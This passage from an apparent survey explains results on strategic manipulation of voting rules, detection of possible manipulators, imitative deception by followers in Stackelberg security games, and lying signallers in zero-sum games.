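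where $C$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the share of elections whose winner would have to change to turn the rule into a dictatorship. This bound applies to neutral rules, which treat all candidates alike. They proved a weaker one for other rules. Neither has any bearing on computational difficulty, because a voter with three candidates can simply try all six rankings.

Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, extended the result to neutral rules with $m\ge 4$ candidates, where trying every ranking soon becomes impossible. The random voter now only shuffles four neighbouring candidates in her ranking, and she gains with probability at least

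$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{10^9\,n^4\,m^{34}}.$$

The lower bound shrinks only polynomially as the election grows, so no neutral rule that is far from a dictatorship can make profitable lies exponentially rare. Isaksson and colleagues conclude that computational hardness "cannot hide manipulations completely". However, for 100 voters and four candidates the bound is below one in $10^{37}$, and the voter would do better to try all 24 rankings.

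The two-voter election isn't neutral, because it breaks ties alphabetically, and many real rules have the same problem with ties. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed the assumption of neutrality. Their bound on the share of elections that some voter can manipulate has $n^{67}$ and $m^{166}$ in the denominator. They didn't try to improve these exponents, since they only wanted to show that the bound is polynomial.

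Friedgut and colleagues raised two reservations that apply to all these theorems about random rankings. Real votes are not uniformly random, and only a small share of voters may have a profitable lie and be able to find it. Under plurality with a fixed number of candidates, for instance, the share of elections that any single voter can manipulate falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, and in a large electorate this protects the result better than complexity does.

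Arguments that computational hardness does little to prevent manipulation usually also assume that the manipulator knows all the other votes. Dey (2016), in *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice*, showed that manipulation becomes intractable under many common rules when the manipulator has only partial information about those votes. But this too is a worst-case result, so it leaves open how often a manipulator with partial information would face a hard instance.

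### Walsh's experiments on single transferable vote

Walsh tested whether STV is hard to manipulate in practice. His program simulates the count instead of trying every ranking, and it considers two options only when the manipulator's vote could save the candidate who is about to be eliminated. It either finds a ranking that elects the chosen candidate or proves that none exists.

The worst-case running time of an earlier algorithm of this kind grows like $1.62^m$, where $m$ is the number of candidates. For 128 candidates, that is more than $10^{26}$. In random elections with 128 candidates and 128 other voters, however, it took just under two hours on average on an ordinary computer of the time. Walsh's improved version took about three minutes and explored around 160,000 branches.

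The search took longest with many voters and many candidates, but in those elections a single voter had very little chance of changing the result. Correlated votes didn't make the search hard either. Walsh also sampled votes from two real elections, one in which ten teams of scientists ranked 32 trajectories for NASA's Mariner spacecraft and one held by a university hiring committee. In almost every election in the experiments, it was easy either to find a manipulation or to prove that none was possible.

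These results are stronger evidence against STV's protection than the theorems about random lies, because they concern a specific rule in use and include real preferences. But they cover only the elections that Walsh sampled, with a manipulator who knows every vote. He tested only coalitions whose members all submit the same ranking. A coalition of about $\sqrt n$ members could elect a randomly chosen candidate about half the time, and larger coalitions took less computation. Coalitions can do more if their members submit different rankings, and Walsh (2009), in *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote*, left open whether finding those rankings is hard in practice.

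In an earlier study of coalitions with weighted votes, Walsh did find some elections that were hard to manipulate under the veto rule, where each voter votes against one candidate. They occurred when the votes were highly correlated and the election was evenly balanced. Adding one voter whose vote was independent of the others made manipulation easy again.

### Detecting possible manipulators

If neither the voting rule nor its complexity prevents lying, an investigator might look for liars after the vote. But the ballots can't prove that voter 2 lied, because she can claim that b, c, a is her true ranking and only she knows whether it is. Dey and colleagues therefore ask whether a voter could have had a reason to submit a false ranking.

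Let x be the winner and $M$ a group of suspects, and assume that everyone outside $M$ voted honestly. $M$ is a coalition of possible manipulators against another candidate y if there are rankings for its members such that

- every member prefers x to y, and
- y would have won if the members had submitted these rankings.

If those are their true rankings, their false ballots have replaced y with a winner they all like better.

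An investigator may or may not have suspects, and may or may not know who would have won an honest election. Dey and colleagues mention sport, where it can be obvious that a team lost on purpose, as in a badminton match at the 2012 London Olympics. This gives four problems:

| | The honest winner, y, is known | The honest winner is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| There is a group of suspects | Are they possible manipulators against y? | Are they possible manipulators against anyone? |
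| There are no suspects | Is any group of at most $k$ voters a coalition of possible manipulators against y? | Is any group of at most $k$ voters a coalition of possible manipulators against anyone? |

For Borda, it is enough to compare the scores of x and y on the ballots of everyone except the suspects. A ranking with x above y gives x at least one point more than y. If there are $s$ suspects, y can therefore win only by leading x by at least $s$ points on the other ballots, or by more than $s$ if x would win a tie. Whenever y has that lead, the suspects are possible manipulators, because their true rankings could have x first, y second and the other candidates in the order submitted. Replacing the suspects' ballots with these rankings never lowers x's score or raises a third candidate's. Since x beat every third candidate on the submitted ballots, none of them would win.

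In the two-voter election, the submitted ballots are a, b, c and b, c, a, and b wins. To test voter 2, the investigator counts only voter 1's ballot, which gives a 2 points and b 1. With one suspect, this one-point lead is enough to make voter 2 a possible manipulator against a, because a wins ties against b. The test constructs b, a, c as her true ranking, which is the one she hid. To test voter 1, the investigator counts only voter 2's ballot, which gives b 2 points, c 1 and a 0. Neither rival is ahead of b, so voter 1 is not a possible manipulator.

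Voter 2 alone is a coalition of possible manipulators, but the two voters together are not, because a could not have won if both preferred b to a. An investigator therefore can't clear every member of a group by testing the whole group once.

The test flags neither voter if voter 2 submits her true ranking. But it would also flag an honest voter 2 whose true ranking was b, c, a. Dey and colleagues suggest that records of many elections with the same voters could help, since a voter who is flagged repeatedly is more suspicious. They leave it to future work to measure how many honest voters the test would flag.

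### Why detection can be easier than manipulation

For Borda, all four detection problems are in P for groups of any size, although manipulation is NP-hard for just two voters. Manipulators must arrange the lower places on their ballots so that none of their favourite's rivals gets too many points. The investigator starts from ballots on which x has already beaten every rival, and so only has to compare x with y.

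Even without suspects, the search is short. For each voter, the investigator calculates how many points y would gain on x if that voter ranked x first and y second. In the example, with b as x and a as y, the gain is 1 for voter 2 and −2 for voter 1. The investigator then adds the largest positive gains from at most $k$ voters and checks whether the total is enough for y to beat x. Voter 2's one point is enough, because b won by one point and would lose a tie.

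Dey and colleagues give the following results for the two problems with suspects:

| Rule | Honest winner unknown, one suspect | Honest winner unknown, any number | Honest winner known, one suspect | Honest winner known, any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rules in general | P | Left open | P | Left open |
| Borda | P | P | P | P |
| $k$-approval | P | P | P | P |
| Maximin | P | Left open | P | NP-complete |
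| Bucklin | P | P | P | P |
| Single transferable vote | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

A scoring rule awards a fixed number of points for each place. Under $k$-approval, each voter's top $k$ candidates get one point each. Bucklin elects the candidate whom at least half the voters rank in their top $l$ places, where $l$ is the smallest number for which such a candidate exists. The difficult entries concern elections with an unlimited number of candidates. If that number is fixed, the investigator can check every combination of true rankings in polynomial time for all these rules.

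The Borda test works for any scoring rule in which the gap between first and second place is no larger than any other gap between neighbouring places. Suppose instead that a rule awards 5, 2, 1 and 0 points. If a suspect ranks x first and y second, y falls three points further behind x. If the suspect ranks x second and y third, y falls only one point further behind, but another candidate gets 5 points for first place. The investigator then has to make sure that no candidate given those points wins, which is the kind of problem that makes manipulation difficult.

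For maximin, detection is no easier than manipulation when the investigator knows the honest winner. Both problems are in P for one voter and NP-complete for two or more. Dey and colleagues proved that detection is hard by adapting a known hard case of manipulation, in which the manipulators want to elect a candidate p. They added a few candidates, one of whom wins on the submitted ballots, so that the suspects could have manipulated against p exactly when the original manipulators could have elected p.

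STV is hard for both the manipulator and the investigator, even if only one voter is involved. The investigator has to find a ranking that would have changed the order of eliminations so that y won, much as a manipulator looks for one that elects p. Walsh's program usually found such rankings quickly, so an investigator might too, but Dey and colleagues did not test this experimentally.

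## A follower who imitates another type

When one player studies another before choosing a plan, the player being studied can deceive the first by acting as if he had different payoffs. This differs from insincere voting, in which the voter lies once, on a ballot.

### Leaders, followers and ties

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a mixed strategy. A follower learns the probabilities, but not which action the leader will draw, and chooses a best response. Patrols fit this description because an attacker can watch a site for weeks before striking. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) lists Los Angeles airport, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshal Service among the users of scheduling systems based on such games.

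The follower may have several best responses. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, he picks the one the leader likes most, and she chooses her mixed strategy with this in mind. If $u_L(x,j)$ is her expected payoff from mixed strategy $x$ and response $j$, the equilibrium is the pair $(x,j)$ with the highest $u_L(x,j)$ among all pairs in which $j$ is a best response to $x$. She can usually induce the response she wants by shifting a tiny amount of probability to make it slightly better for him than the others.

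Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 that a leader who knows the follower's payoffs can find this equilibrium in polynomial time. For each action the follower could take, she solves a linear program (a type of optimisation problem with fast algorithms) to find her best mixed strategy among those that make that action a best response for the follower. She then chooses the strategy that gives her the highest payoff.

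If the leader doesn't know the follower's payoffs, she can try out a series of mixed strategies and see how he responds. Several algorithms choose these trials efficiently, but they assume that he always gives his true best response. Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, point out that he may do better by responding as another type of follower would, which they call imitative deception.

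### The ranger and the poacher

In the main example, a ranger can patrol one of two conservation areas, and a poacher raids one. Black-market prices change during the year, so the poacher is equally likely to be type A or type B. Only the poacher knows his type.

| Ranger patrols | Poacher raids | Ranger's payoff | Type A's payoff | Type B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | Area 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
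| Area 1 | Area 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

If the ranger patrols area 1 with probability $p$, type A expects $3-4p$ from raiding area 1 and $\frac43p-1$ from raiding area 2. Both are zero at $p=3/4$. The ranger prefers him to raid area 1, where she expects $2p-1$, so her best strategy against type A is $p=3/4$, which gives her 1/2. Type B is indifferent at $p=1/2$, where the ranger expects 0. She therefore averages 1/4 against honest poachers.

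A single trial is enough to tell honest poachers apart. If she patrols area 1 with probability 3/5, type A raids area 1 and type B raids area 2. But type A can raid area 2 on that occasion too. It costs him 0.8, because he expects −0.2 instead of 0.6. The ranger then takes him for type B and divides her patrols equally between the areas. He raids area 1, as type B would, and expects

$$\tfrac12\times(-1)+\tfrac12\times 3=1$$

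from every raid, compared with 0 if he had been honest. The ranger's payoff from type A falls from 1/2 to 0. She can't detect the deception, however long she watches, because he does exactly what a real type B would do.

Type B has no reason to imitate type A, because he would then face a ranger who patrols area 1 three quarters of the time and would have to raid that area anyway.

### A policy that removes the temptation

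The ranger could stop trying to learn the poacher's type and use the same strategy against everyone. She would then do best to divide her patrols equally, which gives her an average payoff of 0. A better option is to commit in advance to a policy. For each type the poacher might appear to be, the policy specifies a mixed strategy for her and one of that type's best responses for him. The poacher chooses which type to imitate and then responds as that type. The same model applies to an employer who offers a menu of contracts, or an examiner who sets different exams for candidates who may hide their ability.

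Her best policy keeps the two patrol strategies but breaks type B's tie the other way, against her own immediate interest. If the poacher seems to be type B, she patrols area 1 very slightly more than half the time, so that he raids area 2. A real type B loses almost nothing. The ranger's expected payoff from him drops from 0 to −0.005. But a type A who imitates him must now raid area 2 as well, where he expects −1/3, so he is better off being honest. The ranger averages

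$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac12+\tfrac12\times(-0.005)=\tfrac14-\tfrac1{400}.$$

The policy is incentive compatible, because neither type gains by imitating the other. Gan and colleagues prove that the best incentive-compatible policy is never worse for the leader than the best single strategy, because she can always give every type the same strategy, and then no type gains by pretending.

### Ruinous lies and helpful ones

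A leader who ignores imitation can lose almost all of her payoff. Suppose she chooses top or bottom and the follower chooses left or right. She earns 1 from top and left, a tiny amount $\epsilon$ from bottom and right, and nothing otherwise. Type A always prefers right and type B always prefers left, so a trusting leader plays bottom against A and top against B. But both types prefer her to play bottom. Type B gets 0.2 if he is honest and 0.8 if he imitates type A, even though he then has to play right. The leader then gets $\epsilon$ from both types. If she played top against everyone, she would average 1/2.

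Other lies help both players. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, the leader's payoff comes first in each pair:

| | Follower cooperates | Follower defects |
|---|---|---|
| Leader cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Leader defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

An honest follower always defects, so the leader defects too and both get −2. Gan and colleagues let the follower pretend that mutual cooperation is worth 1 to him instead of −1. The leader then trusts him to cooperate if she does, so both cooperate and get −1.

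This works as long as she can only commit to a definite action. If she can randomise, she needs to cooperate only half the time to make cooperation his supposed best response, and his true payoff is then −2 again. He should instead claim a payoff of 0, which makes cooperation a best response only if she is certain to cooperate. She therefore cooperates, and both get −1. The follower's lie makes up for his inability to honestly promise to cooperate.

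### Why the best policy is hard to find

If followers never lied, the leader could compute the best strategy for each type separately in polynomial time. Imitation connects these problems, because when the leader chooses a strategy for one type, another type may gain by imitating that type. Gan and colleagues prove that, with $k$ types, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee much more than a $1/k$ share of the best possible payoff unless P equals NP. For incentive-compatible policies, the exact limit is $1/k^{1-\varepsilon}$ for any constant $\varepsilon>0$. If the leader may also use policies under which some types lie, $k-1$ replaces $k$. Both results hold even when the follower has only three actions.

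The proofs start from the independent set problem, the opposite of Fortnow's Facebook example. The task is to find the largest group of users in which no two are friends. David Zuckerman showed in 2006 that even roughly approximating the size of this group is NP-hard.

For incentive-compatible policies, each user becomes a type, and all types are equally likely. The leader earns 1 from each type that responds with a certain action, and nothing from the others. To get this response from Ann's type, the leader must play an action that belongs to Ann, which leaves Ann's type with a payoff of 0. The same outcome would give the type of any of Ann's friends more than 0, so if Bob is a friend and the leader tries to get the response from both, Bob's type will imitate Ann's. The types that give the response are therefore a group in which no two users are friends, and the leader's payoff is the size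 of this group divided by $k$.

When lies are allowed, the construction has one extra type, which has probability zero. The leader earns something only when another type imitates it, so she now wants as many types as possible to lie. To make Ann's type willing to lie, the leader has to make honesty unattractive for it, but any way of doing so gives the types of Ann's friends a better lie. So again, no two of the types that imitate the extra type belong to friends.

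A simple algorithm reaches the $1/k$ share. For each type, it finds the policy that earns the most from that type alone. It then multiplies those earnings by the type's probability and picks the type with the largest result.

### Randomising over outcomes

The leader already randomises over actions, but she can gain by also randomising over the follower's response. Suppose a ranger values two areas equally and faces three equally likely types of poacher. Type A is interested only in area 1 and type B only in area 2. Type C's gains are exactly the ranger's losses, so he raids whichever area she patrols less.

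If the policy gives type C a single outcome, he raids one area, which the ranger patrols at most half the time. Type A will imitate him if that is area 1, and type B will if it is area 2. Either way, the ranger can get a positive payoff from only one of the three types, so her average payoff is at most 1/3.

Suppose instead that the ranger patrols the areas equally against type C, and a coin flip determines which one he raids. This makes no difference to him, but a type A who imitates him has to raid the wrong area half the time, for an expected payoff of −1/2. Types A and B therefore reveal themselves, the ranger waits for each in his favourite area, and her average payoff rises to 2/3.

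This change also makes the computation easier. With a single outcome per type, the leader must choose which response to induce from each type and decide which types, if any, will lie. When she randomises, she chooses probabilities over responses instead, and incentive compatibility means that nobody lies, so the problem becomes a linear program. The program is small because she never needs more than one outcome per response. If two outcomes lead to the same response, she can average their mixed strategies without changing anyone's expected payoff.

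| | Nobody gains by lying | Some types may lie |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome per type | Hard to approximate | Hard to approximate |
| Random choice of outcomes | Polynomial time | Hard to approximate |

In many design problems, the designer can rule out lies without losing anything, because she can give honest agents whatever they would have gained by lying. In a Stackelberg game, that isn't always possible. A follower of type A who imitates type B has to play B's response, which an honest follower of type A might not want to play against the same strategy. A leader who rules out lies may therefore have to give up some of her payoff in return for an easier problem.

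For the hard cases, Gan and colleagues wrote a mixed integer linear program. It uses continuous variables for the probabilities and yes-or-no variables for who imitates whom and which response each type gives. Fixing the yes-or-no variables leaves an ordinary linear program. If the number of types is fixed, there are only polynomially many combinations of yes-or-no values to try, so all four versions of the problem are in P.

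### How much imitation costs in random games

Gan and colleagues also simulated games with random payoffs, in which a parameter controlled how strongly the follower's interests opposed the leader's. A leader who naively trusted a lying follower usually earned almost as much, averaged over 50 games, as she would have with an honest one. Some lies in random games help the leader, and these tend to cancel out the harmful ones.

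The loss was greatest when the players' interests were partly opposed. It grew with the number of types and shrank with the number of actions. It was also much clearer when half the types were more hostile than the other half. The ranger's case may therefore be typical of security, where the follower means harm, but it is not typical of games in general.

Because the ranger's policy depends on breaking ties, Gan and colleagues tested whether such policies are fragile by requiring the follower to prefer the intended choice by a minimum margin. The games had five types and payoffs between −1 and 1. A margin of 0.001 did not measurably reduce the leader's payoff, and a margin of 0.01 reduced it by 2% to 3%. A margin of 0.1 reduced it by more than a third in most versions of the problem, and in nine games out of 100 no incentive-compatible policy with a single outcome per type could achieve that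 margin.

### The best false payoffs

If a follower can imitate only a few known types, he can find the best one by trying each. In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) let the follower claim any payoffs. The leader believes the claims and plays the resulting equilibrium, and the follower keeps behaving as if the claims were true.

They found a simple test for what he can achieve. The leader's maximin payoff is the most she can guarantee herself whatever the follower does:

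$$M=\max_x\min_j u_L(x,j).$$

The follower can use false payoffs to induce mixed strategy $x$ and response $j$ exactly when $u_L(x,j)\ge M$. He can't push the leader below $M$, because she would switch to her maximin strategy. As long as she gets at least $M$, he can steer her to $x$ by threatening to respond to every other strategy in the way that hurts her most.

This threat is hard to make believable. The value of a response is linear in the leader's probabilities, so no set of payoffs could produce certain patterns of responses. A leader who noticed such a pattern would know that the follower was lying. Most of the proof consists of constructing payoffs that lead to the same outcome without producing an impossible pattern.

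The follower can find his best lie in polynomial time. For each response $j$, he solves a linear program that maximises his true payoff over all $x$ with $u_L(x,j)\ge M$. He then takes the best result and computes false payoffs that produce it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the leader's maximin payoff is −2. The follower can get at most −1 from any outcome that gives her at least −2, so his claim that mutual cooperation is worth 0 is the best possible lie. In the ranger's game, $M$ is −1/399 and type A's best lie gives him 401/399. He already gets 1 by imitating type B, so he would gain very little from a wider choice of lies.

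The gain can also be large. Suppose that the leader earns 1 only when she plays top and the follower plays left, and nothing otherwise. The follower earns 1 when she plays bottom and he plays left, and 0.1 whenever he plays right. If he is honest, she plays top with probability 0.9, the highest probability at which he still plays left, and he gets 0.1. If he claims that right is worth 0.99 to him, she can play top with probability only 0.01. His payoff rises to 0.99, and hers falls from 0.9 to 0.01.

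When a follower lies about his payoffs, the resulting game may have several equilibria, and the leader may not choose the one he wants. Birmpas and colleagues show that he can avoid this by giving up an arbitrarily small amount of payoff, provided that the leader has a unique best response to each of his actions. They left open how the leader should defend herself against a follower who can claim any payoffs, and expected the problem to be very challenging.

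### Attackers who claim to be pure enemies

In a security game, a defender divides a limited number of guards among several targets and an attacker chooses one target to hit. He always prefers an unguarded target, and she prefers that he hit a guarded one. Gan and colleagues, in their paper on these games, prove that one of the attacker's best lies always leads the defender to play her maximin strategy. She could have worked out that strategy from her own payoffs, so trying to learn his gained her nothing.

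If the defender's maximin strategy gives every target some but not full protection, one of the attacker's best lies is to claim that the game is zero-sum, meaning that his gains are exactly her losses. An attacker can plausibly claim this. The result doesn't extend to all Stackelberg games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the follower's best lie gives the leader −1, which is better than her maximin payoff of −2.

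Their example resembles the game of the two stores, with three units of food in the North store and one in the South, except that the guard now loses 1 if the raider empties either store. If he is honest, she watches North three quarters of the time, and he gains 3/4 on average while she loses 1/4. If he pretends that the North store is worth only one unit to him, she watches each store half the time. He goes North and gains 3/2 on average, while she loses 1/2. In the original version, where she lost whatever he took, she was playing her maximin strategy, so he couldn't have gained from such a lie.

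She can make this lie unprofitable by watching South only 49% of the time whenever he seems to value the stores equally. A raider who really valued them equally would then go South, so an imitator has to go there too, and he can expect only 0.51 units. But if he can claim any value, he can say that the North store is worth 1.01 units and get almost 3/2 again, so she needs a policy that covers every type he might imitate.

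Gan and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for a finite list of types. It finds the policy that does best on the following measure. For each type, take the ratio of the defender's payoff under the policy to what she would get if that type were honest; the lowest of these ratios should be as high as possible. Her worst payoff would be a poor measure, because an attacker who really is a pure enemy holds her to her maximin payoff under any policy. The ranger's problem used her average payoff instead.

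To test whether a given ratio is achievable, the algorithm goes through the types in order, starting with the one from which the defender would gain most if everyone were honest. It gives each target just enough protection to secure the required share of her honest payoff and to stop earlier types from imitating the current one. A binary search then finds the highest ratio for which this works. The resulting policy is incentive compatible. For Stackelberg games in general, the same problem is NP-hard.

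If the list of types is infinite or unknown, the defender can use a heuristic that randomises among the targets the apparent type likes equally. An honest attacker doesn't mind which of them he gets, but an imitator may have wanted a particular one.

In simulations with 100 random types, ignoring manipulation barely lowered the defender's payoff. When Gan and colleagues added a pure enemy to the list, every other type had a useful type to imitate, and a defender who trusted the attacker did much worse than one who used the best policy. That policy sometimes recovered almost all of the payoff she would get if the attacker were honest. The heuristic usually did better than trusting the attacker but worse than the best policy.

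### Lying without knowing the leader's payoffs

All these lies require the follower to know the leader's payoffs, while she doesn't know his. In *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) instead study a follower who starts out knowing only his own payoffs and learns about hers by making false claims and observing her reactions.

In the simplest experiment, the follower claims that one response, say left, is always best for him. The leader then commits to whichever of her actions gives her the highest payoff against left. To learn more, he adjusts his claims until two different strategies are both equilibria. She must value them equally, so he learns the direction in which her payoff rises. By comparing equilibria that involve different responses, he can put her payoffs for those responses on a common scale. He never learns her exact payoffs, but he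 learns enough to work out her maximin strategy and solve the same linear programs as a fully informed follower.

Chen and colleagues prove that this takes polynomial time and polynomially many experiments, but a leader may need exponentially many trials to learn even an honest follower's best responses. Even if she knows all the types he might imitate, her best single-outcome policy is still hard to approximate. Lying is therefore easier than resisting lies in the worst case, but this comparison favours the liar because the results about lying assume that the leader believes every claim.

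The leader also has to believe a long series of contradictory claims. Chen and colleagues suggest that this could happen on an online platform, where a customer can open many accounts and the seller treats each as a new person. In their model, the follower can ask whether a particular outcome is an equilibrium. A real leader would show him only the equilibrium she had picked, and it is an open question whether he can learn to lie as quickly from that.

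### When pretending has a price

Most of these models leave out what the follower loses while he misleads the leader. Type A lost 0.8 on his one false raid, but the analysis counts only what happens afterwards. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) counts every round equally. In its model, the leader announces in advance how she will react to each possible history of responses, and the follower plans all his moves to maximise his total payoff.

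A seller repeatedly offers an item to the same buyer, who has a fixed private value for it. Economists have long known that if the buyer is patient and plans ahead, the seller can do no better than to charge the best single-round price every time. Whenever she tries to use what she has learned, he changes his purchases to mislead her.

A small change to the game can reverse this result. Suppose the buyer's value is equally likely to be 8, 35 or 96. A seller who can charge any of these amounts should always charge 96, which earns her 32 per round on average. Now suppose she can charge only 22, 40 or 61, although she may randomise and make the buyer decide before he sees the price. Her best fixed strategy then has an average price of 35 and earns her $23\frac13$ per round on average.

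With two rounds, the seller can start at a price of 61, stay there if the buyer buys, and drop to an average of 35 if he refuses. A buyer with a value of 96 could imitate one with a value of 35 by refusing in the first round. He would then gain 61 in the second round, but he gains 35 twice, or 70, by buying both times. He therefore reveals his type, and the seller's average rises to $26\frac16$.

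Albert and colleagues show that the leader usually benefits from learning in random games with many types. They look for a group of types whose responses to the leader's best fixed strategy never overlap with those of the other types. The leader plays that strategy until the last round, then switches to one aimed at the group only if the follower has always responded like a member. A follower outside the group would have to choose a worse action in every earlier round to gain once at the end, so with enough rounds, imitation isn't worthwhile.

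The probability that a random game lacks such a group shrinks in proportion to one over the number of types. In a sample of 100 games with two types, five leader actions and five follower actions, the condition held in 40. With five types and 15 follower actions, and still five leader actions, it held in 98 of 100. However, the proof shows only that the leader gains something in the last round, and that gain may be small when spread over a long game.

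The leader gained more in a game of chicken, where both players want a resource and at least one suffers if both take it. Albert and colleagues gave the follower two possible types, ordinary and aggressive. The leader's best average payoff rose from 1/6 in a single round to 0.5 over two rounds and 0.611 over five. Part of this increase may come from her power to promise rewards and punishments, which would help her even if she knew his type.

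Her planning problem is still NP-hard, even with one round. A full policy also has to list a strategy for every possible sequence of responses, so its length grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With a fixed number of rounds and types, she can compute the best policy in polynomial time. For longer games, Albert and colleagues propose a policy that reacts only to the first few rounds and then stays fixed. In their experiments, it earned more and took less time to compute than a policy that reacted only to the previous round.

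Algorithms that let a leader learn still often assume that followers ignore the future. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025), which extends such learning to several followers, assumes that each chooses his best response for the current round. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) shows that a leader can exploit a follower who learns from his own payoffs by first making one of the follower's actions yield high payoffs and then taking advantage of his preference for it.

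## A signaller who announces one rule and follows another

The followers who imitated other types lied about their own payoffs, but a third party who knows more about a game than either player can deceive them both. *Honest signaling in zero-sum games is hard; and lying is even harder!* (Rubinstein, 2019) gives the example of a mechanic who inspects a used car before a sale. He promises to report any problem he finds in a one-hour inspection. But he secretly favours the seller, so he reports that the car is in excellent condition whatever he finds. The buyer and seller then negotiate a price as if he had kept his promise.

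The promise is essential to the lie. If the buyer knew that every car got the same report, he would ignore it.

### Honest signalling

Shaddin Dughmi, a computer scientist, posed the honest version of the problem in 2014, in which the signaller follows the rule he announces. Alice and Bob are about to play a zero-sum game. They know how likely each possible table of payoffs is, but not which table is the true one. Sam, the signaller, sees the true table. He has published the rule he uses to choose a signal for each table, and the rule may involve randomising. Alice and Bob both see the signal, update their beliefs, average the possible tables weighted by those beliefs, and play a Nash equilibrium of the averaged game. Sam wants to maximise Alice's expected payoff.

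Bhaskar, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Hardness Results for Signaling in Bayesian Zero-Sum and Network Routing Games*, write the value of an honest rule as

$$\sum_\sigma \Pr(\sigma)\,\mathrm{val}(\mu_\sigma),$$

where $\mu_\sigma$ is what the players believe after signal $\sigma$, and $\mathrm{val}(\mu_\sigma)$ is the most Alice can guarantee herself on average in the resulting game. Sam can't choose these beliefs freely, because over all the signals they must average out to what the players believed at the start.

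All equilibria of a zero-sum game give Alice the same payoff, and a linear program finds one quickly. The game that follows Sam's signal is therefore easy to solve, and the only hard part is choosing the rule.

### The alleged rule and the real rule

In Rubinstein's lying problem, Sam chooses two rules. He publishes the alleged rule, $\varphi_A$, and secretly follows the real rule, $\varphi_R$. If the true table is $M$, he sends the signal $\sigma=\varphi_R(M)$. Alice and Bob trust the alleged rule, so they play an equilibrium of the game with payoffs

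$$\mathbb{E}\left[M' \mid \varphi_A(M')=\sigma\right],$$

but they receive the payoffs in $M$. Sam may send only signals that the alleged rule could produce. If the two rules are the same, he is honest.

The game of the two stores can illustrate this definition, although the example is not Rubinstein's. Alice is now the raider and Bob the guard. Each store is equally likely to be the full one, with three units of food to the other's one, and only Sam knows which it is. Suppose that after his signal the players believe the North store is full with probability $q$. They then expect it to hold $1+2q$ units and the South store $3-2q$, and Alice's equilibrium payoff is

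$$\frac{(1+2q)(3-2q)}{4}=1-\left(q-\tfrac12\right)^2.$$

This is never more than 1, so no honest rule can give Sam more than 1 on average. She gets an average of 1 by saying nothing, which leaves $q$ at one half.

Suppose Sam promises to name the full store but always names the other one. When North is full, he says South. Bob then watches South with probability 3/4. Alice expects this and goes North with probability 3/4. She reaches the full store unguarded with probability 9/16 and the other store unguarded with probability 1/16, so she averages $\frac{9}{16}\times 3+\frac1{16}\times 1=1.75$ units.

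| What Sam does | Alice's average |
|---|---|
| Promises to name the full store and does so | 0.75 |
| Says nothing | 1.00 |
| Promises to name the full store and names the other | 1.75 |

No other pair of rules gives Alice more. She benefits from the lie even though Sam has misled her as much as Bob.

### How close Sam can get to the best rule

Rubinstein proved three theorems about larger games, where $n$ measures their size. One concerns honest signalling with payoffs between −1 and 1. If the ETH holds, then for some fixed $\varepsilon>0$, finding a rule within $\varepsilon$ of the best takes roughly $n^{\log n}$ steps. Such running times, called quasi-polynomial, grow faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. For $n=1000$, $n^{\log n}$ is about $10^{30}$, while $n^2$ is a million. An algorithm that Yu Cheng and colleagues published in 2015 also takes quasi-polynomial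 time, so the bound was close to the best possible.

Another theorem shows that finding an honest rule that earns at least $1-\varepsilon$ times the best payoff is NP-hard for some fixed $\varepsilon>0$. Cheng's algorithm doesn't help here because a fixed error is larger than the best payoff in the hard games, which is only on the order of $1/n$.

These games give Alice both positive and negative payoffs, which Rubinstein concedes is unusual for a result about percentages. Subtracting a constant from every payoff can bring the best one close to zero, which turns a tiny difference into a huge ratio. He shows that his result doesn't rely on this trick, but leaves open whether it holds when all payoffs are positive.

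The theorem about lying is much stronger. With payoffs between 0 and 1, any pair of rules Sam chooses is within 1 of the best, but finding a pair within $1-2^{-n}$ of the best is NP-hard. For $n=20$, the theorem applies even to an allowed error of 0.999999, so unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a liar a useful result in every game.

### Hiding a puzzle in the signal

The proof of the quasi-polynomial bound starts from a puzzle like colouring a map. Each of $m$ variables takes one of a few values, and each constraint involves two variables, as when neighbouring countries must have different colours. The PCP theorem translates 3-SAT into puzzles of this kind with a gap, meaning that either some assignment of values satisfies every constraint, or every assignment breaks at least a fixed fraction of them.

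Rubinstein divides the variables into about $\sqrt m$ groups of about $\sqrt m$ variables each. There are about as many constraints as pairs of groups, so two random groups have a reasonable chance of sharing a constraint. The game draws a group at random, along with random values for its variables. Alice and Bob each pick a group and fill in values for it. The main part of Alice's payoff is

$$\delta\,\tau_{AZ}-\delta^2\,\tau_{BZ}+\delta^3\,\tau_{AB},$$

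where $\delta$ is a small number. Here $\tau_{AZ}$ is 1 if Alice's values and the random ones break no constraint between them, and 0 otherwise. The other two terms compare Bob's values with the random ones and Alice's with Bob's. Since $\delta^2$ is much larger than $\delta^3$, Bob cares more about agreeing with the random values than about disagreeing with Alice. Other payoffs push both players to pick their groups almost uniformly.

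If the puzzle has a solution, Sam can signal all of it while hiding which group the game drew. Alice copies her values from the solution and earns at least $\delta-\delta^2+\delta^3$. If there is no solution, Bob can choose his values the same way Alice does. He then agrees with the random values about as often as she does, but Alice and Bob contradict each other a fixed fraction of the time, so Alice loses part of the $\delta^3$ bonus whatever Sam signals.

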